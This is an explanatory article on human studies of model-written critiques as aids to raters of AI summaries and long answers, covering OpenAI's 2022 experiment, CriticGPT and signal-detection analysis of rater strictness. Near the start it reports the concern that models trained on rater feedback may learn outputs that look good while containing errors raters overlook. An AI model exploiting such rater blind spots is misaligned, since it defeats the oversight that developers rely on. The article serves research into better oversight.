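# Human studies of model-written critiques as help for raters of summaries and long-form answers

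## What is critique assistance, and what do experiments on it compare?

Critique assistance is a method for helping people judge text that an AI model has written. A language model writes criticisms of a summary or long answer, and a person reads them alongside the text before judging its quality. Experiments compare people who see the criticisms with people who judge the same text without them. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the method as an example of how to amplify human raters.

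### Why raters matter, and what they miss

A rater is a person whom a developer or research team pays or recruits to judge a model's output. The rater's overall judgement, called the verdict, can be a score, a preference between two answers, or a label such as accurate or inaccurate. Developers use verdicts to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model on the verdicts to predict what people approve of, then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers also use verdicts to evaluate finished models.

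Training does not penalize a language model for flaws that raters regularly overlook. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may learn to produce outputs that look good to people but contain errors people fail to notice. Replacing human raters with AI raters does not remove the dependence on people, because developers still use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to test them, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, add that the outputs grow longer and more complex with every model generation. Scalable oversight is the usual name for the problem of giving reliable feedback on outputs that people find hard to evaluate, and for the methods that address it. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight",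 because "scalable" can also refer to the sheer number of outputs.

Summaries and long answers are hard to judge, partly because there is no single right answer to compare them with. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts in seven fields chose between pairs of long answers and explained their choices. The experts gave different weight to completeness, factuality and other qualities. In biology and physics, their agreement was about 0.5 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to the paper, non-experts, who do most such rating, cannot reliably judge whether an answer is correct on its own.

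Long sources also make summaries hard to check. To rate a summary in *FABLES* (2024), a rater must first have read a book of more than 100,000 tokens (word pieces). Raters make mistakes with shorter sources too. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), domain experts reviewed a sample of the passages that raters had marked as errors and found no error in slightly more than half. Reporting a flaw that the text does not have is called a false alarm. The paper suggests that raters may have marked information as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source, although the instructions encouraged them to use text search.

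Omissions pose a different difficulty because nothing on the page marks them. The raters in *FABLES* often complained that summaries left out critical information, and *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The evidence for this is much stronger for models than for people. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with a single error. The judges did well when the error was an addition or alteration but performed near chance when it was an omission, which "leaves no text to point at". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that model reviewers caught 71–86% of the wrong entries planted in an answer key but only 10–15% of the deletions. For people, Fox and colleagues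 cite a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions and about the same share of other errors, so people may miss omissions no more often than other mistakes. Still, model-written critiques can't alert raters to omissions that the model itself overlooks.

Raters can agree closely and still miss many errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three freelance workers check 96 AI-written summaries of short stories, sentence by sentence. The workers agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.85) and found 35 summaries unfaithful to their stories. Errors found in two other rounds of checking raised the number of unfaithful summaries to 60. Many of the missed errors were small changes in meaning. In one story, a man rejects the protagonist and his husband insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. This error is easy to see once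 someone points it out, but only workers who had seen a model's list of possible errors caught it.

### Critiques and the basic experiment

A critique is a short written statement of one specific flaw in an answer, and a critic is a language model that writes critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the story's last words reveal him as "Minecraft Steve". A model's summary of the setting places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. This critique is valid, meaning that whoever the study uses as referee judges the flaw to be real. Saunders and colleagues state that the method assumes checking a critique is easier than evaluating the answer from scratch, much as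 confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it.

An experiment on critiques begins with a set of source texts and an answer for each. To know what raters should conclude, experimenters often use ground truth, a reference judgement against which they score the raters. Some instead write a deliberate flaw into the answer, so they know in advance what raters should find. A critic then produces critiques of the answers. The experimenter randomly assigns raters to the assisted condition, where they see the critiques, or the unassisted condition, where they do not, and keeps everything else the same, including the source, the answer and the instructions. No rater should judge the same text in both conditions, because a second reading benefits from the first. The experimenter then compares what the two groups reported, how long they took and what verdicts they gave.

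Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, tested another kind of help with much the same design. Crowdworkers judged 500 public claims true, false or in between. Some had only a search bar, while others also read a short brief about the claim first. The researchers tested every claim under every condition, ran the study three times to see how much the results varied, and scored the verdicts against those of professional fact-checkers.

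Random assignment keeps the more careful raters from ending up in one group. Running the conditions at the same time also matters. Jain and colleagues asked online raters to check single sentences for factual accuracy, in several waves. Unassisted accuracy in that pool rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, apparently through practice. They ran a fresh unassisted group each time. If they had compared assisted raters from the third wave with unassisted raters from the first, they would have wrongly attributed more than seven points of accuracy to the assistant. Even with a large sample, a study still needs this kind of control. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters but describe the comparisons between their conditions as observational, so something other than the help may explain the differences.

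### Four outcomes

Such an experiment can measure four outcomes: the number of flaws a rater reports, the share of those flaws that the answer really has, the time from opening the task to submitting it, and how often the rater's overall verdict matches ground truth. A gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the others. The number of flaws is the easiest to measure because counting requires no ground truth. Checking whether the flaws are real requires someone who can judge them, such as an expert or the person who planted the errors. Training uses the verdict, so the other three outcomes matter for training mostly through their effect on it.

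An invented example shows how much the outcomes can differ. A rater has to label ten summaries of council minutes accurate or inaccurate. Four of the summaries contain one error each, and the other six are sound. Working alone, the rater finds two of the errors and labels the other eight summaries accurate. With assistance, the rater also sees one critique per summary, written by a critic. The critiques of the four flawed summaries are valid, and the rater accepts them all. The critiques of the six sound summaries are all mistaken, but four are hard to dismiss, and the rater accepts those too. For example, the rater accepts the critique "The minutes give no cost for the bridge" because they never reach page 31, where the cost appears.

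| Outcome | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 2 | 8 |
| Reported flaws that are valid | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Minutes per summary | 10 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The assisted rater reports four times as many flaws, finds twice as many real ones, works faster, and gives fewer correct verdicts. Assistance lowers accuracy only on the sound summaries, so the overall result depends on how many of them the experimenter includes. Let *p* be the share of summaries that contain an error. If the rater's habits stay the same, accuracy is 1 − *p*/2 without help and 1/3 + 2*p*/3 with it. Assistance therefore raises accuracy when *p* is above 4/7 and lowers it when *p* is below 4/7. An experiment that uses mostly flawed answers will make a critic like this one look better than it would if most answers were sound. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates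 on flawed and on sound answers, does not depend on *p*. Here it is 75% without help and 67% with it.

Something similar happened in *STORYSUMM*. Three new workers read a list of possible errors proposed by GPT-4, wrote down whether they agreed with each, and then labelled the whole summary. They caught 75% of the hard-to-detect unfaithful summaries, while unassisted workers caught 37.5%. They also rejected about 15 of the 36 summaries that the final labels count as faithful, and their balanced accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 79.2% for the unassisted workers. However, the comparison favors the unassisted workers, who followed a more careful procedure of labelling individual sentences. Subbiah and colleagues also counted every error the unassisted workers found as real when building the final labels, so that group could not raise a false alarm.

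### Other kinds of help

Critiques are one form of what Jain and colleagues call rater assistance, in which a model points out flaws or does part of the rating work and a person gives the verdict. The alternative is to collect human and model verdicts separately and then combine them. Both approaches aim for complementarity, which means that people and a model judge better together than either does alone. Assistance also risks over-reliance, which means that raters accept the model's help when it is wrong. This risk probably depends on how much of the conclusion the help already contains.

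Evidence alone contains the least of the model's own judgment. One version of the fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues tested showed only search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, and left the inference to the rater. Other versions added the model's reasoning, verdict, or confidence score. A critique is closer to a verdict than to evidence, because it asserts a fault and argues only against the answer. A model asked for a critique also tends to write one whether or not the answer deserves it. Saunders and colleagues had their model critique even perfect answers, and used a separate score to estimate whether each critique was good.

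Arguments for both sides are meant to correct that one-sidedness. Jain and colleagues showed one group of raters two complete write-ups, one concluding that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) were more elaborate. The debaters quoted evidence, and the judge could interact with them and gave probabilities instead of only naming a winner.

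In principle, a list of things to check directs the rater's attention without giving answers, but some lists also include answers. For the claim that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, one of the briefs by Fan and colleagues contains the question of who invented social security and an answer from the web. Shi and colleagues had a model divide each task into subtasks, fill in the answers it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. On one of their datasets the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed the model's answers. In another condition, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and hid the model's confidence.

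Chat is the most open-ended form of assistance. OpenAI envisioned assistants that would answer raters' questions as well as point out flaws. This complicates experiments because what raters learn depends on what they think to ask, so two people in the same condition may receive quite different help.

### Origins

The idea that models could help people evaluate models goes back to three proposals from 2018. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier subproblems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, worried that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. They considered a system that both gives answers and points out flaws in answers, but because those flaws might also need checking,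 they proposed a contest between two models with a human judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described recursive reward modeling, in which each trained system helps the user evaluate the next. For example, a user who cannot easily score a whole novel might manage it with helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters. Fact-checking researchers tested written help on people. In a 2020 study by Fan and colleagues, briefs made of questions and answers raised crowdworkers' accuracy by 10% over a search bar alone, while briefs in general cut the average time per claim from 8.8 minutes to around 7. About 45% of the crowdworkers who received a human-written question-and-answer brief never used the search bar, even though accuracy was lower without it. Two years later, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave model-written critiques to raters of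 summaries.

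## Do raters find more flaws when they see a model's critiques?

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters who saw model-written critiques of a summary recorded about 50% more flaws than raters who did not. OpenAI gives the same figure for model-written summaries in particular. The experiment used GPT-3-style models, which were far weaker than today's, but it remains the most direct test of whether critiques help people find flaws in summaries.

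### The task

Raters criticised topic-based summaries, which cover only one aspect of a text. A question might ask what an article says about the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury, or what a story says about a character's disappearance. OpenAI's contractors wrote the questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles (mostly news). They looked for topics that took more than a keyword search to summarise. They usually included one topic that the text did not cover, for which the correct summary was an empty one. Most other summaries were two to ten sentences long.

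Saunders and colleagues chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) for the experiment because they expected critiques to help raters more with longer texts. The critic had been trained only on shorter texts, but its critiques did not seem to get worse on the longer ones.

Every question had three answers. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote the first. A contractor wrote the second honestly, then wrote the third to mislead. The misleading answer had to be clearly wrong but slow to expose, for instance by contradicting a detail buried in the text or leaving out something important that readers easily overlook. Raters judged each answer either with or without critiques, which made six conditions. Six raters worked on each question, one per condition, and none had seen the text before.

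Saunders and colleagues asked raters to write as many different critiques as they could think of, while reading only as much of the text as they needed. They set no time limit and told raters to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, so unassisted raters did not miss flaws for lack of time. The researchers had first tried to measure how help affected raters' choices between two answers, but found that task harder to work with and switched to having raters list flaws.

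The rater gave each flaw a category and a severity of minor, medium, major or critical, each meant to be about twice as serious as the one before. "Coverage" meant that the summary left out relevant content, "accuracy" meant that it gave wrong information, and "coherence" meant that it was confusing or badly written. All other flaws went in a fourth category. The rater also scored the whole answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. The raters were hourly contractors, fluent in English, and 19 of them are named in the paper's acknowledgements.

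### The critic and its list

To build the critic, Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained model with supervised learning, training it to reproduce what people had written. They collected the data in rounds. Contractors first wrote questions and summaries. A model trained on these produced new summaries, which the contractors criticised. A model trained on the criticisms then wrote its own critiques, and the contractors marked which ones were valid and helpful. For topic-based summaries, the final training set held 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of helpfulness. One model learned all the tasks together, so it could write a summary, criticise it and estimate whether the criticism was good.

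The contractors who wrote the critic's training critiques came from the same pool as the raters in the experiment. Saunders and colleagues say they used models to "bootstrap" the raters into being more careful, and they think the critic probably wrote only what some rater would have written. In a separate test, raters found the critic's critiques helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people.

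The raters in the experiment probably found more flaws because the list of critiques gave each of them several more chances to notice something, not because the model understood the texts better than they did. The critiques were like notes from colleagues of uneven ability. No group received notes from actual colleagues, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on a model having written them.

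To make the list, Saunders and colleagues had the critic write eight critiques of each answer at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At 0 the model almost always picks its most likely next word, and at higher values it varies more. They used 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest by the model's own helpfulness score:

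score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer when asked whether the critique is valid and helpful. Raters saw the scores beside the critiques. They could use a button to copy a critique into their own list, then edit it or leave it unchanged. They could also ignore the model's critiques and write their own.

The eight critiques sometimes repeated the same point. In one sample that Saunders and colleagues published from their tests of the critic, the summary describes Noël Oakeshott's family and mentions that she had four children. Five of the eight critiques are slightly reworded requests for the children's names. The other three are a request for the number of sons and daughters, a claim without details that the summary contains inaccurate information, and an objection that it leaves out her father's opposition to her marriage.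 The researchers had removed duplicates from the samples in much the same way as from the lists in the experiment.

### What the raters recorded

Assisted raters recorded about one and a half times as many flaws as unassisted raters, with increases in all three kinds of answer, and did not take appreciably longer. Most of the flaws they recorded came from the model's list, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took from it. They took about as many critiques as the total number of flaws unassisted raters found, so they must have written only around half as many of their own.

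The list therefore added to the raters' own work but also replaced some of it. That may be harmless, because a rater who has already spotted a flaw has no reason to type it out if it is on the list. But raters may also search less once they have a list to choose from, and the counts would look the same in either case.

Assisted raters used only some of the critiques they saw. Saunders and colleagues published ten questions from the experiment, drawn at random from those in which all three assisted raters had used at least one critique. Across these questions, 30 assisted raters used 38 critiques out of at most 240, since some may have been duplicates. The share over the whole experiment is probably lower, because this sample leaves out raters who used none. Raters also used critiques that the model had scored low, including one with a score of 0.04.

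Even so, a list of suggestions can influence what people record. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, people who saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks adopted them often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. Raters in the 2022 experiment also had reason to accept suggestions, because their instructions asked for as many flaws as possible and the button let them add a suggested one with a click. The 50% figure counts every flaw they recorded, valid or not. Some of the extra flaws were certainly real, because assisted raters also caught more of the errors that contractors had deliberately put into the misleading answers.

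Assisted raters recorded more flaws in every category and at every level of severity, including major and critical, though minor flaws increased most. Among the categories, coverage flaws increased most, followed by a modest increase in accuracy flaws. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content.

Extra critiques are easiest to find for coverage. A few sentences about a 2,000-word passage must leave most of it out, so a critic can nearly always name something missing, and people will disagree about whether it belonged in the summary. One model-written answer listed the Isle of Man Treasury's duties, from the annual budget to the census. The unassisted rater gave it 7 and recorded no flaws. The assisted rater gave it 5 and recorded a medium flaw from the list of critiques because the answer did not say that the Treasury is the government's finance department, though some readers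 would not consider that omission a flaw.

Accuracy critiques depend less on taste, and here the list could help raters make specific complaints instead of vague ones, which are far less useful to a developer. One misleading summary of Andrew Birkin's character said that he had moved into a silver bus. The unassisted rater wrote only that the summary misconstrued "certain details of the text". The assisted rater chose a critique from the list that said the text never mentions Birkin moving into a silver bus.

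Assisted raters criticised more of the model's answers (78%, compared with 54% for unassisted raters) and also gave lower scores (an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

It is possible to work out where that drop came from. When they collected critiques for training, Saunders and colleagues required raters to write at least one for any answer scored below 7. If the same rule applied in the experiment, as the published samples suggest, then every answer without a critique scored 7. The average score of the criticised answers follows:

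- unassisted: (5.6 − 0.46 × 7) / 0.54 ≈ 4.4
- assisted: (4.9 − 0.22 × 7) / 0.78 ≈ 4.3

The two averages are almost the same, so once raters had found something to criticise, they were about equally harsh with or without help. Nearly all of the drop came from answers that an unassisted rater would have given a perfect score.

Finding more flaws could matter for training, because a reward model cannot learn which of two answers is better if raters give both the same score. Raters left 46% of the model's answers uncriticised without help but only 22% with help, so assisted scores distinguish between more answers. The new distinctions are noise, however, if the extra critiques are not valid, for example if raters mark down a good summary over a trivial omission.

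### Four critiques or eight

In a trial earlier in the project, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques that raters saw. The ranges are one standard error.

| Critiques shown | Flaws recorded per answer | Gain over no critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | – |
| 4 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 43% |
| 8 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 77% |

Raters recorded 0.32 more flaws per answer with the first four critiques, and the next four added nearly as many, 0.25. Still, with eight critiques, raters recorded only one additional flaw for about every 14 critiques shown. Saunders and colleagues also attached supporting quotations to the critiques, but this had no effect on the number of flaws raters found.

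The 77% gain is well above the 50% in the main experiment, although raters saw eight critiques in both. Saunders and colleagues do not explain the difference. Some of it may be chance. Combining the two standard errors gives the 77% gain a standard error of about 16 points, so 50% is less than two standard errors below it. The critic, the answers or the raters' experience may also have changed during the project. The 50% figure is the better one to quote because it comes from the main experiment, which included three kinds of answer.

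### One story, six raters

One of the published questions asks what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the story, soldiers take her father away. She runs upstairs to fetch his gloves, can't find them, and still feels guilty. The misleading answer changes one word of the honest one, so that the soldiers come for her mother. The model's answer is wrong in a different way, because it includes only Yafa's fear that the soldiers would take her candy.

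| Answer | Rater without critiques | Rater with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: soldiers came to take Yafa's father | Minor coverage flaw: leaves out the gloves. Score 6 | Medium coverage flaw: leaves out the gloves. Score 5 |
| Misleading: soldiers came to take Yafa's mother | Major accuracy flaw: it was the father. Score 5 | Critical accuracy flaw: it was the father. Score 7 |
| Model: Yafa feared for her candy | Major coverage flaw: leaves out the soldiers coming for her father. Score 3 | Critical accuracy flaw: the answer is incorrect, and her father was taken. Score 1 |

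Each of the six raters recorded exactly one flaw, so help did not increase the count here. The two raters who read the honest answer complained about the same omission, and both raters of the misleading answer saw that the parent was wrong. In all three rows, the assisted rater chose a higher severity. These rows don't show that the critiques caused this, because the raters chose the severities and each rater was a different person. A single row mixes the effect of help with ordinary differences between two people, and only an average over many questions can separate them.

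For the honest and misleading answers, the raters copied the model's critique word for word. For the model's own answer, the critique on the list was only "The answer is incorrect", with a score of 0.36. The rater kept that sentence and added what had really happened, including the gloves. This critique counts as one taken from the model, although the rater wrote the useful part.

The oddest score is the 7 from the assisted rater who had just recorded a critical error. It was most likely a slip, perhaps from reading the scale upside down, since the other six perfect scores across the ten published questions came with no critiques. Even so, a reward model trained on these scores would learn to score the answer about Yafa's mother as perfect, and the unassisted rater's 5 would be better training data.

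On a question about government offices in Azerbaijan, the list of critiques helped a rater find an error, as its designers had hoped. In the honest answer, the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by "the police service and ministry staff", and the misleading answer replaces the police service with judges. The unassisted rater recorded two omissions but missed the change. The assisted rater chose a critique from the list that identified the change and marked it as a major error. Both raters scored the answer 5, so the scores alone do not show that the critiques made a difference.

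### Later tests

No one appears to have repeated the summary experiment with a current model. Saunders and colleagues warned that their setup might be hard to replicate because it required large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training. Those requirements are now much less of an obstacle. In 2022 they were already surprised by how helpful critiques from InstructGPT models were, though those models had not been trained for the task, and a researcher today could prompt a far better model to act as critic. Saunders and colleagues also released the misleading answers, the flaws written into them and the critiques that raters used, so a repeat would mainly require raters' time.

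OpenAI's next study was mostly about code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. The 2022 critic had learned only by imitation, but for CriticGPT they also used reinforcement learning to reward critiques that people rated highly. Contractors reviewed programs either from scratch or starting from a form that CriticGPT had filled in. Their reviews covered the serious problems substantially more often when they started from the filled-in form. They often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, much as raters in 2022 had chosen critiques from the list more often than they wrote their own.

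A smaller part of the same study is closer to summaries and long answers, since most of the data had nothing to do with code. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

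The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were presumably worse than average. If it had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of all answers, the same share that second raters marked down without critiques. CriticGPT would still have been useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but that is different from helping a person see a flaw in a given answer.

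*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) applied a similar procedure to summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had already marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. A language model proposed possible errors, with instructions to miss as few as possible, and human annotators decided which ones were real. They found inconsistencies in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto listed as consistent. In some cases, they couldn't tell whether the model's suggestion was an error. The study had no group that reread the summaries without suggestions, and annotators would have found some of the 128 just by rereading carefully.

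Across these studies, people approved many texts in which they would accept a flaw once a model pointed it out. The number depends on what counts as a flaw. In the 2022 experiment, where any complaint counted, model-written critiques roughly halved the share of model answers that people left uncriticised. Only about a quarter of the DeFacto summaries had a factual inconsistency, and a similar share of the "flawless" ChatGPT answers that CriticGPT had picked out had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The comparison is loose because the texts, models and people all differed, but it is consistent with the large number of minor flaws in the 2022 counts.

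In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 people judge model-written answers to multiple-choice questions, critiques of those answers, and critiques of the critiques. They recorded how often people chose the right option, while Jain and colleagues scored verdicts on single sentences. Neither study measured how many flaws people found. The STORYSUMM study, in which workers read GPT-4's list of possible errors, is the closest to a replication, but its two groups followed different procedures.

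One large recent study found no such gain. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues had teams check whether published research could be reproduced, some with help from general-purpose language models. The teams with this help had no measurable advantage and tended to detect fewer major errors. They did not work from a list of specific critiques, and checking a research paper is much harder than checking a paragraph against a short text, so the result does not contradict the 2022 experiment. But it is a reason not to assume that a newer model will help people find more flaws whatever form the help takes.

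## Are the extra flaws real, and do they matter?

On answers that contain a deliberate error, most of the extra flaws appear to be real. The evidence comes from a check that Saunders and colleagues ran on their own 2022 result. They worried that a rater who sees eight criticisms of a summary may accept a few bad ones, in which case raters would list more flaws only because they are easy to persuade. The check needed people who already knew what was wrong with the summaries, because a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a sound critique of a poor one.

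### Errors planted on purpose

The contractors who wrote the misleading answers also wrote a critique of the flaw they had deliberately put in each one, called the intended flaw. Most answers had only one. After the experiment, each contractor read what the raters had written about that contractor's answers, marked whether the raters had found the intended flaw, and judged whether each new critique was valid. The ranges below are one standard error.

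| Misleading answers only | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the intended flaw | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid share of all critiques | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws beyond the intended one, per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that model-written critiques help people notice errors that exist. Assisted raters found the intended flaw two thirds more often than unassisted raters. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 50%, which is lower than its detailed figures imply.) These errors also mattered, because the contractors had instructions to make them severe. But assisted raters still missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

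The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups are independent, the 18-point difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The gain is therefore about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly one time in a hundred. About 80 to 100 answers would give a standard error of 5 points, so the result is probably based on about that many.

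The evidence is much weaker for flaws the author had not planned. For these, the gain is 0.06 per answer, with a standard error of about 0.08. Critiques may have helped raters find more of them, but the experiment was too small to show it. This matters because the errors in a model's ordinary output are also unplanned.

The number of bad critiques also rose. Dividing the valid critiques per answer by the valid share gives the total number of critiques:

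- without help: 0.62 / 0.73 ≈ 0.85 per answer, of which about 0.23 are invalid
- with help: 0.96 / 0.71 ≈ 1.35 per answer, of which about 0.39 are invalid

So roughly one in three of the critiques that assistance added was invalid. An invalid critique may do little harm when the answer is misleading, since that answer deserves a low score anyway, but it would wrongly lower the score of a sound answer.

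The count of valid critiques may also overstate how many different problems raters found. Excluding unplanned flaws, raters recorded 0.44 valid critiques per answer without help and 0.72 with it. In both groups, that is about 1.6 for each answer on which the rater found the intended flaw. Either some answers had more than one intended flaw, or raters often recorded the same error twice in different words.

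All these figures depend on the judgment of the contractor who wrote each misleading answer. That writer was best placed to say whether a rater had found the intended flaw. The writer's judgment of other critiques is less reliable, because the raters came from the same pool of contractors and both could make the same mistakes. Writers rejected more than a quarter of the critiques even from unassisted raters, so either raters often complain without cause or writers were hard to persuade. Each writer had also written the honest answer to the same question, and may have been reluctant to accept a complaint that applied to both. For example, both answers about the Yafa story leave out the gloves.

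### Sharper raters or stricter ones?

Every misleading answer was flawed by design, so the check could not measure how often raters find fault with sound answers. Without that figure, we can't tell whether assisted raters criticised more answers because they had become better at telling flawed answers from sound ones or because they had become more willing to criticise.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates people's ability to detect something from their willingness to report it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) illustrates the need for this with hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also increases their false memories. Hypnosis may improve memory, or it may only make people more willing to report things they are unsure of. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based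 Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs.

For a rater, the hit rate *H* is the share of flawed answers that the rater marks as flawed. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound answers that the rater marks as flawed. In the theory, each answer gives the rater an impression of how bad it is, and the rater rejects the answer if that impression passes a threshold called the criterion. Flawed answers make a worse impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Two measures then describe the rater:

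- sensitivity: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- criterion: c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d′ means the rater is better at telling flawed answers from sound ones, and 0 means the rater cannot tell them apart. A negative c means the rater leans towards finding fault, so a lower c means a stricter rater. The two measures fully separate ability from strictness only if the rater's impressions of both kinds of answer follow bell curves with the same spread.

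*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people taking a memory test, and its numbers can also be applied to raters. Suppose one rater rejects 84% of flawed summaries and 16% of sound ones, while another rejects 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling flawed summaries from sound ones. They differ in c, which measures bias toward accepting or rejecting and is 0 for the first rater and about −1 for the second. In a test with only flawed summaries, the second rater looks much better. With equal numbers of flawed and sound summaries, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%.

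The 2022 experiment included no answers certified as flawless, so it could not measure false alarms. Even the honest answers had real flaws, so when assisted raters criticised more of them, some of the new complaints may have been justified.

The figures for the model's own answers illustrate this uncertainty. Raters criticised 54% of these answers without help and 78% with it. If, for illustration, 80% of the answers were really flawed, the unassisted figure would fit a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The assisted figure would fit the rates in either of the last two rows of the table.

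| Raters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Answers criticised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 60% | 30% | 54% | 0.8 |
| Assisted, if sharper | 90% | 30% | 78% | 1.8 |
| Assisted, if only stricter | 83% | 57% | 78% | 0.8 |

The raters in the last row are no better than before at telling flawed answers from sound ones, but they catch many more flawed answers and criticise exactly as many answers as the raters who are better at telling them apart.

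The check with intended flaws rules out only part of this explanation. A rater who merely becomes harsher will not name a specific hidden error, so the list must have pointed some raters to errors they had overlooked. But a rater who accepts more items from a list will accept more invalid critiques along with more valid ones. In the check, raters found the intended flaw about 67% more often and recorded about 70% more invalid critiques. Looser acceptance would produce similar increases like these. The STORYSUMM study cannot settle the question either, because its unassisted workers could not raise a false alarm.

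Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured a change in strictness alone, though in language models rather than people. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one. The models always saw the customer reviews that exposed the broken requirement, but the researchers varied how much detail they saw about the steps supposedly taken to reach each recommendation. In the version where the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the models caught more than 98% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. They also wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones with no account of the steps and 60% with the most detailed accounts. Over that range, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while d′ changed little, although d′ is hard to estimate when hits are close to 100%.

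About four fifths of the increase in wrong rejections came from three of the five models. Some of the increase arose because the models could not tell which restaurant a review described, so they had trouble confirming that a recommendation was good. Naming the restaurant removed that problem, but the same three models still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts grew longer. Chen and colleagues tested accounts that defended an answer, whereas critiques attack one, so the result does not predict how critiques affect people. It does show that extra text can make a judge reject more answers without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

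### Nit-picks

A flaw can also be real and still not matter. Saunders and colleagues report that some of the critiques found with assistance were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky". For example, in one sample from their tests of the critic, all five critiques of a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights are about the word "principals", which should be "principles". The rater marked the three that gave the right spelling as valid and helpful, and rejected the two that suggested adding an "l" or an "a".

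Another sample is more typical of a useful list. The question asks what an article says about measures against the coronavirus, and the rater accepted six of the eight critiques. Three of the six make the same point, that the answer includes unnecessary information. Only one identifies a factual error, noting that the article does not say a Navy ship was moving people away from places with many infections. A reader who wants to know whether the answer is true needs that critique far more than the others, but a simple count weights them all equally.

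The list may have encouraged nit-picking, because it was ordered by a helpfulness score that Saunders and colleagues suspect was biased towards nit-picks over severe flaws. The three correct spelling complaints scored between 0.58 and 0.73, while a critique that exposes a serious error can score much lower. To check that the critic was not too fussy, the researchers also asked raters to mark which critiques were clearly helpful, and raters marked people's critiques this way much more often than the model's. But this test used only answers in which people had already found something to criticise, so it did not show how the critic responds to a sound answer.

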